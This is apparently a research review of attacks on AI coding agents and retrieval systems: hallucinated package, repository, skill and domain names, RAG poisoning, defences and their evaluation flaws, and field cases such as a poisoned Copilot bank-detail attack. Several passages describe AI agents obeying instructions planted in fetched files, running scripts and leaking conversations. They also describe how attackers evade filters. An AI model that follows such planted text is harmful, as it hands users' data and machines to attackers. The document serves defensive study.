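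In *PackMonitor*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead restrict what the model can write. Their program monitors the output for an install command, then blocks any token that can't lead to a name on an approved list. If the list held only numpy, numba and pandas, a model that had written "num" could continue only with "py" or "ba". The real list contained 706,618 PyPI names, stored in a form that lets the program find the permitted tokens quickly. The program doesn't restrict the rest of the response.

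With this restriction, the share of recommended packages that were invented fell from between 3.3% and 8.4% to zero across five small open models, and responses took 1.07 to 1.28 times as long. The share must be zero because the model cannot complete a name that isn't on the list. A model that would have invented a name must now write a real one, which may be unrelated to the task, and Liu and colleagues don't measure how often this happens.

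The guarantee also depends on what the list contains. If an attacker registers an invented name and the operator then updates the list from PyPI, PackMonitor will permit the attacker's package. An older list would exclude it, but would also exclude every legitimate package registered since. A company could instead approve packages itself, but it would have to keep the list current. Liu and colleagues tested only names that follow Python's install command, so their results don't cover, for example, packages that a coding agent writes into a requirements file.

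Registries can also reserve names before an attacker takes them, as PyPI does with its prohibited list. This would be practical for the hundred or so names that several models invent, but not for all 205,474 names from the 2024 study, most of which may never recur. Registries would need to repeat the sampling as models change, because the reserved names would otherwise stop matching the ones that models invent.

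### Wrong owners for new repositories

A repository's address on GitHub consists of the owner's account name and the repository's name. People tend to remember only the repository's name. If a user gives a coding assistant only that name and asks it to clone (download) the repository, the model has to supply the owner. In *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when the model supplies the wrong owner. In an attack they call HalluSquatting, the attacker registers the wrong address in advance and puts instructions for the assistant in the files there.

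The researchers first asked six models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic for the command to clone each of 15 repositories, 100 times per model and repository, without web search. The models gave the wrong owner 92.4% of the time for the ten repositories that dated from 2025 and were trending on GitHub. For the other five, which were well known and created between 2013 and 2018, they were wrong only 0.9% of the time.

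The old repositories were also very popular, each with more than 180,000 stars, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of age from that of popularity. But the only recent repositories that any model got right were created before that model's training data ended. The others were probably not in the training data, and the models nearly always guessed instead of responding that they didn't know.

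The paper's abstract gives the maximum rate for repositories as 85%, but its body gives 100%. The detailed results support the higher figure, because in 53 of the 60 combinations of a recent repository and a model, the model never gave the correct owner. The 85% figure doesn't match the maximum for any measure in those results, and the paper doesn't explain it.

When a model names the wrong owner for a repository, the error is useful to an attacker only if that account name is free. In 27% of the 6,000 answers about recent repositories, the model named an account that nobody had registered. Many other answers named existing accounts unrelated to the project, and a few contained a placeholder such as "username". An existing account could still lead the user to the wrong code, but an outsider couldn't claim it just by signing up.

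#### Transfer between models

The six models produced 1,616 distinct addresses for the recent repositories, of which 18 were both available to register and produced by at least two models. As with packages, only a few of the invented names are of much use to an attacker. For each of two repositories, all six models gave the same available address, which made up about a third of the 600 answers.

In the shared errors, the model often used the repository's name as the owner's name too. An address of this form was the most frequent candidate for six of the ten repositories, and five of those six account names were available. An attacker could guess such addresses without consulting a model, but the project's developers could also guess them and register the matching account first.

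Spira and colleagues also report that in 26 of the 60 combinations, a single address made up more than half of a model's answers. They conclude that registering that address would intercept most downloads in each of those combinations. This overstates the result, because in some of them the most common answer was the correct address or named an existing company's account.

### Skills with a second name

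Skills have a similar weakness with a different cause. ClawHub, a marketplace for a family of personal assistants that includes OpenClaw, gives each skill a display name and a separate identifier. When a user asks for a skill by its display name, the assistant has to work out the identifier. Spira and colleagues found that it often dropped a word from the name, or turned the display name into an identifier that didn't exist. They attribute the dropped words partly to ClawHub's installation guide, which uses "skill" so often that models seem to treat it as filler.

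With one of the most popular skills, four models chose the same unregistered identifier in 38 of 40 attempts and never chose the correct one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to install 14 skills ten times each and chose an unregistered identifier in 127 of the 140 attempts (91%). In the same test with three of the skills, OpenClaw and two related assistants, ZeroClaw and NanoClaw, chose an unregistered identifier in 85 of 90 attempts.

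The researchers selected these 14 skills because their names contained a word that assistants tend to drop or didn't match their identifiers. The 91% is therefore not an estimate for all of ClawHub, which offered more than 56,000 skills. A skill whose name and identifier match may well install correctly.

### From a wrong name to a harmful action

To test the whole attack on coding tools, Spira and colleagues registered the wrong address that models most often gave for one trending repository. They asked each tool to clone the repository by name, 20 times per configuration. They counted an attempt as a success if the tool fetched their copy and then carried out the action planted in it. That action was either to run a script ("script" in the table) or to misuse one of the tool's own functions ("function"), for instance by sending the conversation to the researchers' server.

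| Coding tool and model | Fetched the researchers' copy | Carried out the planted action | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor, Claude Sonnet 4.5 (script) | 7 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 25% |
| Cursor, GPT-5.2 Codex (function) | 7 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 20% |
| Cursor CLI, Grok Code (script) | 17 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 30% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 (script) | 10 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 20% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 (function) | 10 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 35% |
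| Windsurf, SWE-1.5 (script) | 20 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 65% |
| Copilot Chat, GPT-4.1 (script) | 7 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 35% |
| Cline, KAT-Coder-Pro (script) | 11 of 20 | 9 of 20 | 45% |

Some tools read the planted files as soon as they cloned the repository. Others read them only after the user sent a harmless second message, such as a question about how to run the program. None refused because of what the files contained, even when the planted instructions were crude and openly addressed to an AI agent.

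The personal assistants did worse, with overall attack success rates of 40% to 100%. The rate was 100% for every combination that used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 80% for OpenClaw with Claude Opus 4.6. With GPT-5.4, OpenClaw leaked the conversation every time but handed over control of the computer in only 40% of trials, because the model inspected the skill's scripts and sometimes refused to run them.

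These rates are imprecise because each comes from only 10 or 20 trials. Four successes in 20 trials are compatible with a true rate of about 8% to 42%, and 10 in 10 with any rate above about 72%. The choice of repository also favoured the attacker, because five of six models, when asked without web search, had given the same wrong address for it 76% to 87% of the time.

For the skills, the researchers measured the two stages separately and multiplied the results. They published only harmless copies on ClawHub and added the harmful content on their own machine. The trials therefore did not test ClawHub's automated security checks, which might have blocked the harmful version. Spira and colleagues note that earlier researchers found ways around such checks and discovered hundreds of malicious skills on the marketplace.

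### Looking up the source before fetching it

A coding assistant is much more likely to find a repository's correct address if it searches the web before cloning. In one set of experiments on Cursor CLI, 1,381 runs produced an address. The address was correct in 93.4% of the runs where the assistant had searched first and in 0.9% of those where it hadn't. The assistant decided when to search, so this wasn't a controlled comparison, but such a large gap is hard to explain any other way.

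Users can't easily control whether a model searches by rewording their request. Gemini 3 Flash searched 99% of the time when told to clone a repository, but 2% when asked to print the command for cloning it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched 21% of the time in the first case and 49% in the second. Spira and colleagues therefore recommend that developers build the search into the tool, so that it can't fetch anything until it has looked up the source.

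A search can still return the wrong project. When told to clone one repository that shared its name with another project, Gemini searched every time but gave a wrong address in 55% of runs. An attacker might also try to get a forged repository into the search results, but these experiments didn't test that.

Search is less reliable on ClawHub, where the ranking depends partly on descriptions that the skills' authors write. Three skills with Chinese documentation didn't appear in the top ten results for English requests. An assistant that installs the top result could then install an attacker's skill even after searching.

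Spira and colleagues also propose that platforms reserve the wrong names that models are likely to invent, or forbid two owners from using the same repository name. The second measure would block this attack, but it would also stop unrelated projects from sharing a name and interfere with the ordinary practice of copying a project to modify it. GitHub replied that registering an available name is expected behaviour and that the risk comes from the models and tools. ClawHub said it was considering reserved names and a mandatory lookup before installation.

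### Invented web domains

Models also invent web addresses, and an attacker can register the domain and put a fraudulent site there. *Phantom Squatting*, a June 2026 report by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, covers 913 brands. The team sent 685,339 requests to two small commercial models from 2025 and collected 2.1 million distinct URLs. About 37% of these led nowhere, and security databases already listed 0.6% as malicious.

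The team designed its requests to exploit known weaknesses, such as a model's tendency to accept a false premise, so these rates don't describe ordinary use. One request asked for the administrative dashboard of a postal service's online marketplace, which prompts the model to give an address whether or not such a page exists.

Unit 42 reports that about 250,000 invented domains are open to registration, but its own breakdown doesn't support that figure. Of the 809,455 URLs that led nowhere, it classes 89% as invented pages or subdomains on domains that already have an owner. Only about 88,000 of the URLs used a wholly unregistered domain, so they can't contain more than about 88,000 unregistered domains.

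The team gave priority to domains that a model produced even at its most predictable setting, and to those that both models produced. The same two kinds of repetition make a package name valuable. The team then watched for anyone registering these domains.

On 18 February 2026, five of the six combinations of model and setting produced addresses on an unregistered domain that appeared to belong to a national postal service. Someone registered the domain on 10 April, 51 days later, and used it for a close copy of the postal service's site that offered visitors a malicious Android app. In another case, the gap was 23 days, and the attacker had used an AI coding assistant to build a site that stole payment details.

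Both domains were used in real fraud, but Unit 42 doesn't show that either attacker got the name from a model, or that a model sent any victim to the site. The names combined a brand with an obvious word such as "app", a pattern fraudsters have long used without models. In a third case, an attacker had registered a bank's name followed by "business" 11 months before the models produced the same domain. Unit 42 reasonably takes this as confirmation that such names are predictable, but it also shows that attackers think of them independently. Unit 42 doesn't report how often fraudsters register similar domains that the models never produced, so its six cases can't show that fraudsters are more likely to register the invented ones.

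The watch list can still be useful, because predicting a fraudulent domain helps a defender however the attacker chose it. A new domain has no bad reputation for a filter to detect, but an early warning lets the filter's operator inspect the site as soon as it appears. Brands could also register the most likely domains themselves. With up to 88,000 domains for 913 brands, each brand would have nearly 100 on average, so most would have to choose the few that both models give consistently.

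## Tests of defences and what is wrong with them

An operator can try to stop a planted document before it enters the collection, during the search, after the search or while the model writes its answer. The operator can also trace a wrong answer to its source once someone notices it. Most published defences check the documents the retriever selected. At that stage, the system has the question and only a handful of documents to examine.

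### Before indexing and at retrieval

The simplest check before indexing rejects exact copies. A more elaborate one, DRS (Directional Relative Shift), finds the directions in which the embeddings of documents the operator trusts hardly vary, and flags any new document that lies unusually far out in one of them. Its threshold is meant to flag 1% of clean documents. When Kumar and Sahaym re-implemented DRS and tested it on four collections, it flagged an average of 10.3% of clean documents and missed 85% of the PoisonedRAG texts for Natural Questions.

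In their benchmark of 13 attacks, Zhang and colleagues found that retrievers' dot-product scores are easier to exploit than cosine scores, especially for attackers with access to the retriever. The dot product is the cosine multiplied by the lengths of the two embeddings, so a planted document can score higher by having a longer embedding. If the question's embedding has length 1, a clean document with a cosine of 0.8 and a length of 1 scores 0.8, but a planted one with a cosine of 0.6 and a length of 2 scores 1.2. Yang and colleagues showed that a re-ranker can also help, but their own attack got past it more than half the time on Natural Questions.

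### Checking each passage separately

A perplexity filter measures how predictable a text is to a language model:

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × Σ log p(tokenᵢ) )

Here n is the number of tokens and p(tokenᵢ) is the probability the model assigned to token i, given the tokens before it. If every token has a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. The operator measures the perplexity of some clean documents, sets a threshold near the top of their range and discards any document above it. This catches the strings of odd characters that some white-box attacks produce, but a language model can write a false passage as fluently as a true one. In *TrustRAG*, Zhou, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that the perplexities of clean and planted texts overlapped considerably. In Kumar and Sahaym's test, a perplexity filter missed all the PoisonedRAG texts for Natural Questions.

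*Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues, 2025) looks instead for passages crowded with words from the question and its answer. Its filter, FilterRAG, has a small language model answer the question from each passage alone. The filter then counts how often words related to the question or to that answer occur in the passage, and divides by the number of different words in it. A planted passage with 18 such occurrences and 30 different words scores 0.6, while a clean article with 24 occurrences and 120 different words scores 0.2, so a threshold of 0.4 would separate them.

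A short, clear statement of the truth can also score highly. Edemacu and colleagues acknowledge that a high threshold lets planted texts through and a low one removes clean texts. Their second version, ML-FilterRAG, replaces the threshold with a classifier that also uses perplexity and two other measurements. But the classifier needs labelled examples of planted texts, so it may do worse on attacks that look different from those examples.

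### Looking for groups of similar passages

Texts that an attacker plants for the same question usually resemble one another. TrustRAG's first stage divides the retrieved passages into two groups by their embeddings and looks for a group whose members are unusually similar. Before discarding a group, it checks how much wording the members share. Without this check, it might discard clean passages grouped with a single planted one.

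The second stage takes place during generation. The model first writes out relevant information from its training. It then compares this with the remaining passages, sets aside those that conflict or seem irrelevant, and selects which source to answer from. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B gave the attacker's answer to questions from Natural Questions under the PoisonedRAG attack.

| Planted texts per question | No defence | First stage only | Both stages |
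|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 50% | 9% |
| 2 | 93% | 2% | 1% |
| 3 | 97% | 3% | 1% |
| 4 | 98% | 19% | 1% |
| 5 | 98% | 6% | 2% |

A single text has nothing to form a group with, so the first stage does little against it and the defence relies mainly on the second, which depends on the model's prior knowledge of the subject. Llama could answer 70% of these questions without documents. On HotpotQA, where it could answer only 38%, accuracy with TrustRAG was lower, at 66% to 74% compared with 82% to 85%. A model has no prior knowledge of a supplier's new bank details, so the second stage would probably protect a company's private facts much less well. Zhou and colleagues report that TrustRAG also takes about twice as long as an undefended system.

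GuardRAG, published by Jiao and colleagues in October 2026, looks for groups without consulting the model. It retrieves ten passages instead of five and removes near-duplicates. It then groups the rest by similarity, using a threshold that it works out afresh for each question. Each group of three or more gets a suspicion score:

suspicion = relevance × log(size + 1) × 1 ÷ spread

Relevance is the cosine between the question and the centre of the group, and spread is the average distance of the members from that centre. Five planted passages with a relevance of 0.85 and a spread of 0.2 score 7.6. Three clean passages with a relevance of 0.75 and a spread of 0.4 score 2.6. GuardRAG deletes the group with the highest score and gives the model everything else.

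With five planted texts per question, GPT-4o gave the target answer 23% to 40% of the time without GuardRAG, depending on the question set, and 0% to 8% of the time with it. For Llama-2-13B, GuardRAG cut the rate from 77–87% to 2–8%.

However, the rule has no minimum score, so GuardRAG deletes a group whenever there is one with three or more passages, even if every passage is clean. In ordinary retrieval with no attack, it removed 11.4% of clean passages. When Jiao and colleagues added paraphrases of correct passages, it removed 35.6%, and accuracy fell from 90% to 72%. Keeping several correct documents on a subject is one of the best protections against planted text, but GuardRAG might delete the extra documents.

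Clustering also assumes that the planted texts share a style. *ShieldRAG* (2026) points out that clustering filters have difficulty removing all the planted texts when they come from several different attacks, because their styles differ.

### Tracing a wrong answer

If a user reports a wrong answer, the operator can look for the document responsible by removing each document from the context in turn and asking the question again. If the answer changes only when the fourth document is missing, that document is the likely cause. With ten documents, this takes eleven runs of the model, including the original. The method can fail when several planted texts agree, because removing one leaves the others to support the same answer.

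Tracing doesn't protect the first victim, and it can't begin until somebody notices the error, but deleting the source it finds protects later users. Kumar and Sahaym's survey covers the tests of two tracing tools, RAGForensics and RAGOrigin. In the RAGOrigin data, all 500 planted texts contained the target question word for word and none of the 9,500 clean ones did, so a text search could have told them apart.

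### Seven defences against the same attacks

Researchers choose the attacks and settings for testing their own defences, so their results are hard to compare. Zhang and colleagues tested seven defences under the same conditions, using GPT-4o mini. The table gives some of the results for Natural Questions. InstructRAG has the model explain how the documents support its answer, AstuteRAG has it compare the documents with its own knowledge, and RobustRAG is the voting system with certified results. The first two columns of figures show how often the attacker got the chosen false answer, and the third shows how often the attacker got a refusal.

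| Defence | PoisonedRAG, black-box | CorruptRAG, rewritten | JamOracle (refusal) | Accuracy under Phantom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 88% | 87% | 99% |
| Perplexity filter | 60% | 89% | 88% | 96% |
| InstructRAG | 57% | 62% | 0% | 98% |
| AstuteRAG | 58% | 69% | 1% | 95% |
| RobustRAG | 31% | 26% | 11% | 84% |
| TrustRAG | 5% | 4% | 1% | 82% |

The perplexity filter made almost no difference. InstructRAG and AstuteRAG stopped nearly all the forced refusals but were much less effective against false answers. This makes sense because a text that only tries to prevent an answer doesn't give the model a competing claim. TrustRAG was the best by a wide margin, keeping the attack success rate at 6% or less for all 13 attacks.

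Zhang and colleagues nevertheless describe TrustRAG's protection as limited. The attack success rates on Natural Questions don't support that, but the accuracy figures give some reason for caution. Under the PoisonedRAG attack, a system with TrustRAG answered 68% of questions correctly, gave the attacker's target answer to 5%, and failed in some other way on the remaining 27%.

The retriever selected none of the Phantom attack's planted texts, so any loss of accuracy in the last column comes from the defence itself. TrustRAG lowered accuracy by 17 percentage points. Zhou and colleagues, however, report that it raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 71% to 82% on clean retrieval from Natural Questions. A defence that draws on the model's own knowledge may help a system that starts with poor answers and harm one that starts with good ones.

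Claude resisted planted texts markedly better than the other nine models that Zhang and colleagues compared. An operator may therefore gain as much from changing the model as from adding a filter.

### What the filters were detecting

PoisonedRAG's published code puts a copy of the question in front of each false passage, but its published data files contain only the passages. A filter tested on texts that the code assembles could score very well by looking for the question, without detecting anything about the false claim.

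Kumar and Sahaym examined the texts used in 21 published evaluations of defences. At least eight evaluations used planted texts that contained the target question word for word. Another five used planted texts that could be identified by their length or repetition. In one of these, the planted texts had 119 to 162 words and every clean text had exactly 100, so a word count alone gave an AUROC of 0.999. Two evaluations used neither kind of text, and Kumar and Sahaym could not classify the other six from the published material. Zhang and colleagues' benchmark is one of the eight, which is a reason to treat its favourable results with some care.

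Kumar and Sahaym deleted the copied question from the original PoisonedRAG texts for Natural Questions and changed nothing else. They tested several filters, including RAGuard, which checks whether the two halves of a document differ in predictability and whether the document is unusually similar to the question. RAGuard's AUROC was 0.953 with the copied question and 0.758 without it.

The table shows what each filter did at its normal setting. The miss rate is the share of planted texts that the filter let through.

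| Filter | Miss rate with the question | Miss rate without it | False-positive rate with the question | False-positive rate without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGuard | 19.1% | 76.3% | 6.5% | 6.1% |
| RAGDefender | 4.5% | 17.2% | 2.5% | 11.7% |
| TrustRAG, first stage | 0.0% | 7.0% | 14.9% | 15.3% |
| Duplicate filter | 67.8% | 98.9% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Search for the exact question | 0.0% | 88.2% | 2.5% | 2.3% |

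Kumar and Sahaym included the filter in the last row to show how much a filter could achieve from the copied question alone, not as a serious defence. On the texts that contained the question, it did at least as well as RAGuard, RAGDefender and TrustRAG's first stage on both measures. The duplicate filter raised fewer false alarms but missed most of the planted texts.

TrustRAG and RAGDefender lost much less than RAGuard because they look for groups of similar passages, and the planted texts for a question still resemble one another after the question is removed. But that similarity comes from how PoisonedRAG makes its texts, and an attacker who plants one text per question doesn't produce it.

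A defence with a high removal rate can still leave the model without documents to answer from. Kumar and Sahaym ran TrustRAG's published code on a system that retrieved only five passages. When the planted texts included the copied question, they took all five places for 86 of the 100 questions. TrustRAG removed 99% of the planted texts, but left the model with no documents for 84 questions.

### Keeping the ranking and losing the decision

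Most filters give each document a score and remove those above a threshold. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen planted document scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counted as half. It does not measure whether the operator has chosen a good threshold.

Suppose clean documents score between 0.01 and 0.10 and planted ones between 0.90 and 0.99. A threshold of 0.5 separates them perfectly. If a new attack then produces planted documents that score between 0.20 and 0.30, they still outrank every clean document, so the AUROC is still 1. But the filter lets them all through, because they score below its threshold of 0.5.

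Something similar happened to Kumar and Sahaym's own filter. On a medical collection, it caught every planted text. They then padded the planted texts to a normal length without adding meaningful content. The AUROC fell only to 0.953, but the miss rate rose from 0% to 98.6%, and 94% of all the planted texts reached the model's context. The filter had learned to treat short documents as suspicious, and its threshold depended heavily on length. When they retrained it without the length measurement, it missed only 2.6% of the padded texts.

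A new threshold can partly fix this kind of failure. With the threshold reset to allow a 5% false-positive rate, the original filter missed 32.1% of the lengthened texts instead of 98.6%. No threshold helps if the filter's scores no longer separate poisoned texts from clean ones. When the researchers removed both the copied question and the unusual length, the AUROC on the medical collection was 0.503, which is no better than chance.

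RAGuard's failure on Natural Questions was mostly of the second kind. Even with its threshold reset to a 5% false-positive rate, it missed 79.6% of the texts without the question. An operator who saw only the 76.3% miss rate at the normal setting couldn't have known whether adjusting the filter would help. Researchers therefore need to report both AUROC and the error rates at the setting they recommend. Only one of the 21 evaluations reported a ranking measure such as AUROC, and 12 gave no false-positive rate at the setting intended for deployment.

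### What false alarms cost

A missing false-positive rate matters because each question involves several documents. If a filter wrongly flags each clean document with probability f, and n clean documents are retrieved independently of one another, the chance of losing at least one is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With f at 5% and n at 10, this is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, so a filter that passes 95% of clean documents would still interfere with about 40% of ordinary questions. Reducing f to 1% lowers the figure to about 10%.

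Attacks are also likely to be rare. Suppose one question in 1,000 is attacked, with five planted texts among its ten documents, and the filter catches all five. Over the 1,000 questions, the filter also removes about 500 clean documents, or 100 for every planted one, so nearly all the removed documents that someone reviewed by hand would be false alarms.

The calculation assumes that false positives are independent, but they aren't for filters like GuardRAG, which delete whole groups of documents. Such a filter might remove five documents from one question and none from the next. With ten documents per question, a 5% false-positive rate could then mean that 10% of questions lose half their documents. Fewer users would notice a problem than if false positives were independent, but those who did would be worse off.

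A model can still answer correctly after a defence deletes a document. When Jiao and colleagues added near-identical copies of correct passages to the clean retrieval, GuardRAG removed 27.2% of the clean passages and accuracy stayed at 90%. Deletion does the most damage when no other document contains the answer.

Some filters have false-positive rates far above 5%. In Kumar and Sahaym's tests on four collections, where the retrieved documents included planted ones, TrustRAG's first stage removed 24.4% of clean documents on average. A filter can achieve a low miss rate by removing nearly everything. On the financial collection, TrustRAG's first stage missed fewer than 1% of the planted texts but removed 66.5% of the clean ones.

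### Limits of the re-analysis

Kumar and Sahaym propose two measurements to predict where filters will look better than they are, the share of planted texts that contain the question and the share whose length is normal for the collection. The prediction was in the wrong direction for 40 of 90 combinations of collection, attack and defence, which is little better than chance. They claim only that it works for whole collections, but they tested it on four, which is too few to establish that.

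The collections were also small, with 21,000 to 34,000 documents, and each result covers 40 questions. For three of the four, the researchers generated the planted texts from published templates. One of the ten defences was their own, and they don't recommend it. They re-implemented most of the others, which can introduce errors. In an earlier draft, they reported that DRS flagged 94.5% of clean medical documents because of a mistake in their implementation. The corrected figure is 3.5%.

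A reasonable objection to the comparison is that it used a re-implementation of RAGuard's filter, with thresholds based on at most 200 clean documents. Looking for the copied question is also arguably a legitimate defence, even if it misses texts without the question, because leaving the question out can reduce how many planted texts are retrieved. In Kumar and Sahaym's small collection, the retriever still selected 93% of the texts without the question. In the full collection of 2.7 million texts, however, leaving it out reduced the average number of planted texts in the top five results from 4.79 to 2.40.

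Zhou and colleagues could point out that the re-analysis tests only TrustRAG's first stage, while their own results show that the second stage provides much of the protection. They also tested the whole system with and without the copied question. When the system used the model Mistral Nemo, attacks succeeded 1% to 14% of the time with the question and 1% to 11% without it. Their paper says they used the version without the question throughout, but Kumar and Sahaym found that the published attack code always includes the question.

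The count of 12 missing false-positive rates is also slightly unfair to some systems. It includes PRA-RAG, which combines information from groups of passages instead of flagging individual documents, so it has no obvious false-positive rate to report. A better measure for such a system is the accuracy it loses when there is no attack.

None of these replies solves the main problem, which is that a test on texts containing the question can't show how a filter would perform on texts without it. The re-analysis also didn't test whether filters can distinguish a planted text from the kind of genuine correction that CorruptRAG imitates.

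### Attackers who know the defence

An attacker may be able to read the paper that describes a filter and write texts that avoid it. Relatively few of the tests allow for this. Zhang and colleagues tested the seven defences against published attacks without adapting the attacks to them, so their results are best read as an upper limit on how well those defences would work.

Jiao and colleagues tested GuardRAG against an attacker who knew how it worked and could see its responses. This attack succeeded 23% of the time, compared with 6% for the ordinary attack. With no defence, the new attack succeeded 77% of the time. GuardRAG therefore still prevented most of the false answers, but accuracy was only 64%. In a milder test, where the planted texts formed two distinct groups, the success rate stayed at 6%. All of these tests used five planted texts, and Jiao and colleagues acknowledge that the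 filter becomes unreliable when only a few planted texts are retrieved.

Kumar and Sahaym attacked their own filter in a similar way, with up to 500 queries per document, and its miss rate rose from 3.0% to 97.7%. They then tried the same texts, without further changes, on other filters. RAGuard's miss rate rose from 16.2% to 89.7% and RAGDefender's from 0% to 36.8%. TrustRAG's first stage missed only 6.9%, but its false-positive rate rose from 19.8% to 48.7%. An attacker who prepared texts specifically for these filters would probably do better.

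Zhou and colleagues call one of their tests of TrustRAG adaptive. They varied the meaning, logic and style of the planted texts, and attacks succeeded between 1% and 9% of the time. This is a useful test of whether the defence depends on near-identical texts, but the attacker did not use the filter's responses, so it is a weaker test than the one applied to GuardRAG.

Certified voting withstands an attacker who knows the defence, but only while planted passages are a minority of those retrieved. In Zhang and colleagues' main tests on Natural Questions, planted texts usually made up most of the five retrieved passages, so the guarantee didn't apply. Attackers seeking a particular false answer got it from RobustRAG 23% to 31% of the time.

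## Reports from deployed systems

In a laboratory test, the researchers supply both the attack and the system. Reports on deployed products can show that an attack works on a system the researchers didn't build, or that somebody other than a researcher has tried it. To confirm harm, a report would also have to identify a victim and a loss, and show that the planted text or the model's mistake caused the loss.

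### False bank details in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot can answer employees' questions from their company's emails and files. The security company Zenity demonstrated that an outsider could make it give an employee the wrong bank details for a supplier, with a citation to a file that looked legitimate. MITRE added the demonstration as a case study to ATLAS, its catalogue of attack techniques. Zenity Labs' *Techniques from Zenity's GenAI Attacks Matrix Incorporated into MITRE ATLAS* lists the techniques added with the case study, which describe the attack step by step.

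The attacker first finds out which sources Copilot searches (Gather RAG-Indexed Targets). The attacker doesn't need a compromised account, because outsiders can add text to some kinds of source, for example by sending an email. The attacker then studies how the assistant lays out its context (Discover LLM System Information). Useful details include the characters that separate retrieved documents from the user's question and the words the system treats as names of functions or objects.

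Next, the attacker writes text that Copilot will retrieve when a user asks about the supplier's bank details (Retrieval Content Crafting), and revises the instructions in it until they work consistently (LLM Prompt Crafting). The attacker can also disguise the text so that a person is unlikely to notice it (LLM Prompt Obfuscation). The attacker then places the text in a source that Copilot indexes (RAG Poisoning) and waits for a user to ask the question.

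When the employee asks, the planted text enters the context. Part of it can imitate the format of a retrieved document, so the model treats it as a separate file (False RAG Entry Injection). Copilot then gives the attacker's account number and cites a reputable file as the source, which is an example of Citation Manipulation. That technique covers wrong citations, invented ones, and correct citations attached to the wrong data. If the employee pays, the result fits MITRE's Impact tactic, which includes business processes that look normal but serve the attacker.

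The false citation is the most worrying part, because people often treat a citation as a sign that an answer is reliable. If the cited file is genuine, an employee who opened it might find a different account number, or none, so checking the source would still help. The attacker planted both the false account number and instructions telling the model how to present it. A model that ignored the instructions might still repeat the number, but probably without the misleading citation.

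This is stronger evidence than a test on a research system, because Zenity got the false answer from a product that companies use. But the payment is only part of the scenario, and Zenity names no company that lost money. It also gives no success rate, so the attack may have worked on nearly every attempt or only after many failures.

### An empty package with thousands of downloads

In *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, Bar Lanyado, a researcher at Lasso Security, reported asking four models from OpenAI, Google and Cohere nearly 48,000 programming questions. Several of the models recommended a Python package called huggingface-cli, which didn't exist. In December 2023 he registered the name with an empty test package. He also uploaded a package with a nonsense name to estimate how many downloads came from automated scanners. After three months, he counted more than 30,000 genuine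 downloads of huggingface-cli.

The nonsense package helps to rule out scanners, but it can't show why people wanted huggingface-cli. The Register's *AI hallucinates software packages and devs download them* (2024) explains that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, has a real tool with that name. Users get it by installing a differently named package. Someone who knew the tool could easily have assumed that the package had the same name, without asking a model. *Hallucination Creates Security Holes*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives a lower count of more than 15,000 downloads and says that generated code, bad advice on forums and users' own errors could all have contributed.

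Published instructions probably added to the download total. By February 2024, Alibaba's installation guide for the research project GraphTranslator told users to install the package. Anyone who followed the guide would have downloaded it, whether the mistake came from a model or a person. Hugging Face also called the package in one of its projects until Lanyado pointed out the mistake.

The experiment shows that developers, even at large companies, will install a package under a name that models invent. It doesn't show how many did so because of a model. A researcher registered the package, which was empty, so this was not a criminal attack, although ITPro covered it under the title *Hackers take advantage of AI hallucinations to sneak malicious software packages*.

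Lanyado also found that some registries' rules limit which invented names an attacker can exploit. The registry for .NET, Microsoft's programming platform, reserves prefixes such as "Microsoft" and "Google" for their owners. Only 21.2% of the .NET requests that produced an invented name gave one that an attacker could have exploited.

### A package name that spread through skills

A better test would use an invented name that doesn't belong to any real tool. Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, found one, react-codeshift, which combines the names of two real JavaScript tools, jscodeshift and react-codemod. On 14 January 2026, Eriksen registered it on npm as an empty package.

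Accounts of what followed disagree about what 237 repositories did. 張 (2026), in *幽靈依賴*, reports that 237 code repositories automatically downloaded the package within a few weeks. A summary on daily.dev also reports that 237 repositories downloaded it. Eriksen, in *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, reports that 237 GitHub repositories mentioned the package's name.

Nearly all of those repositories contained copies of the same material, so models didn't invent the name separately for each of the 237 mentions. Eriksen traced the name to a change on 17 October 2025 that added 47 skills written by a language model to one repository, apparently without human review. At least two of the skills told agents to run react-codeshift. About 100 copies of the repository kept the file in the same place, one user copied it into more than 30 of their own repositories, and somebody translated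 it into Japanese.

The package had far fewer downloads, with about 74 on the first day and then 4, 1, 3, 1 and 3 on the next five days. Eriksen explains that a newly claimed package of this kind normally gets 60 to 100 downloads on the first day, from registry mirrors and security scanners, and then none. The 12 later downloads were therefore unusual, and Eriksen attributes them to agents following the skills. That is plausible, but download counts don't identify who or what made the requests, which could also have come from a person trying the command or another researcher investigating it.

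Lanyado's huggingface-cli package averaged more than 300 downloads a day, compared with two or three for react-codeshift after the first day. The cases differ in many ways, but one would expect this gap if most of the interest in huggingface-cli came from people who already knew the real tool.

Eriksen's case also shows that an invented name can become dangerous even if a model invents it only once. People copied one model's mistake into files that other agents read as instructions. An agent using the skill would find the wrong command every time, even if it would never have invented the name itself. But a written command is easy to search for and delete. Eriksen registered the name before any attacker did and concludes that nobody was compromised.

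### Recommendations planted in assistants' memories

Microsoft (2026) reported in February that companies were trying to plant advertising in the memories of AI assistants. When a visitor to a company's website clicks a button labelled "Summarize with AI", the visitor's own assistant opens with a prompt already filled in. The prompt includes a request to summarize the page and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant saves this, it may favour the company in later conversations.

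Microsoft's researchers reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies. The companies worked in more than a dozen industries, including health, finance and law, and one sold security products. The most aggressive prompts were meant to store whole passages of marketing copy in the assistant's memory. Microsoft traced the practice to freely available tools, including website plugins, which their makers advertise as a way to "build presence in AI memory".

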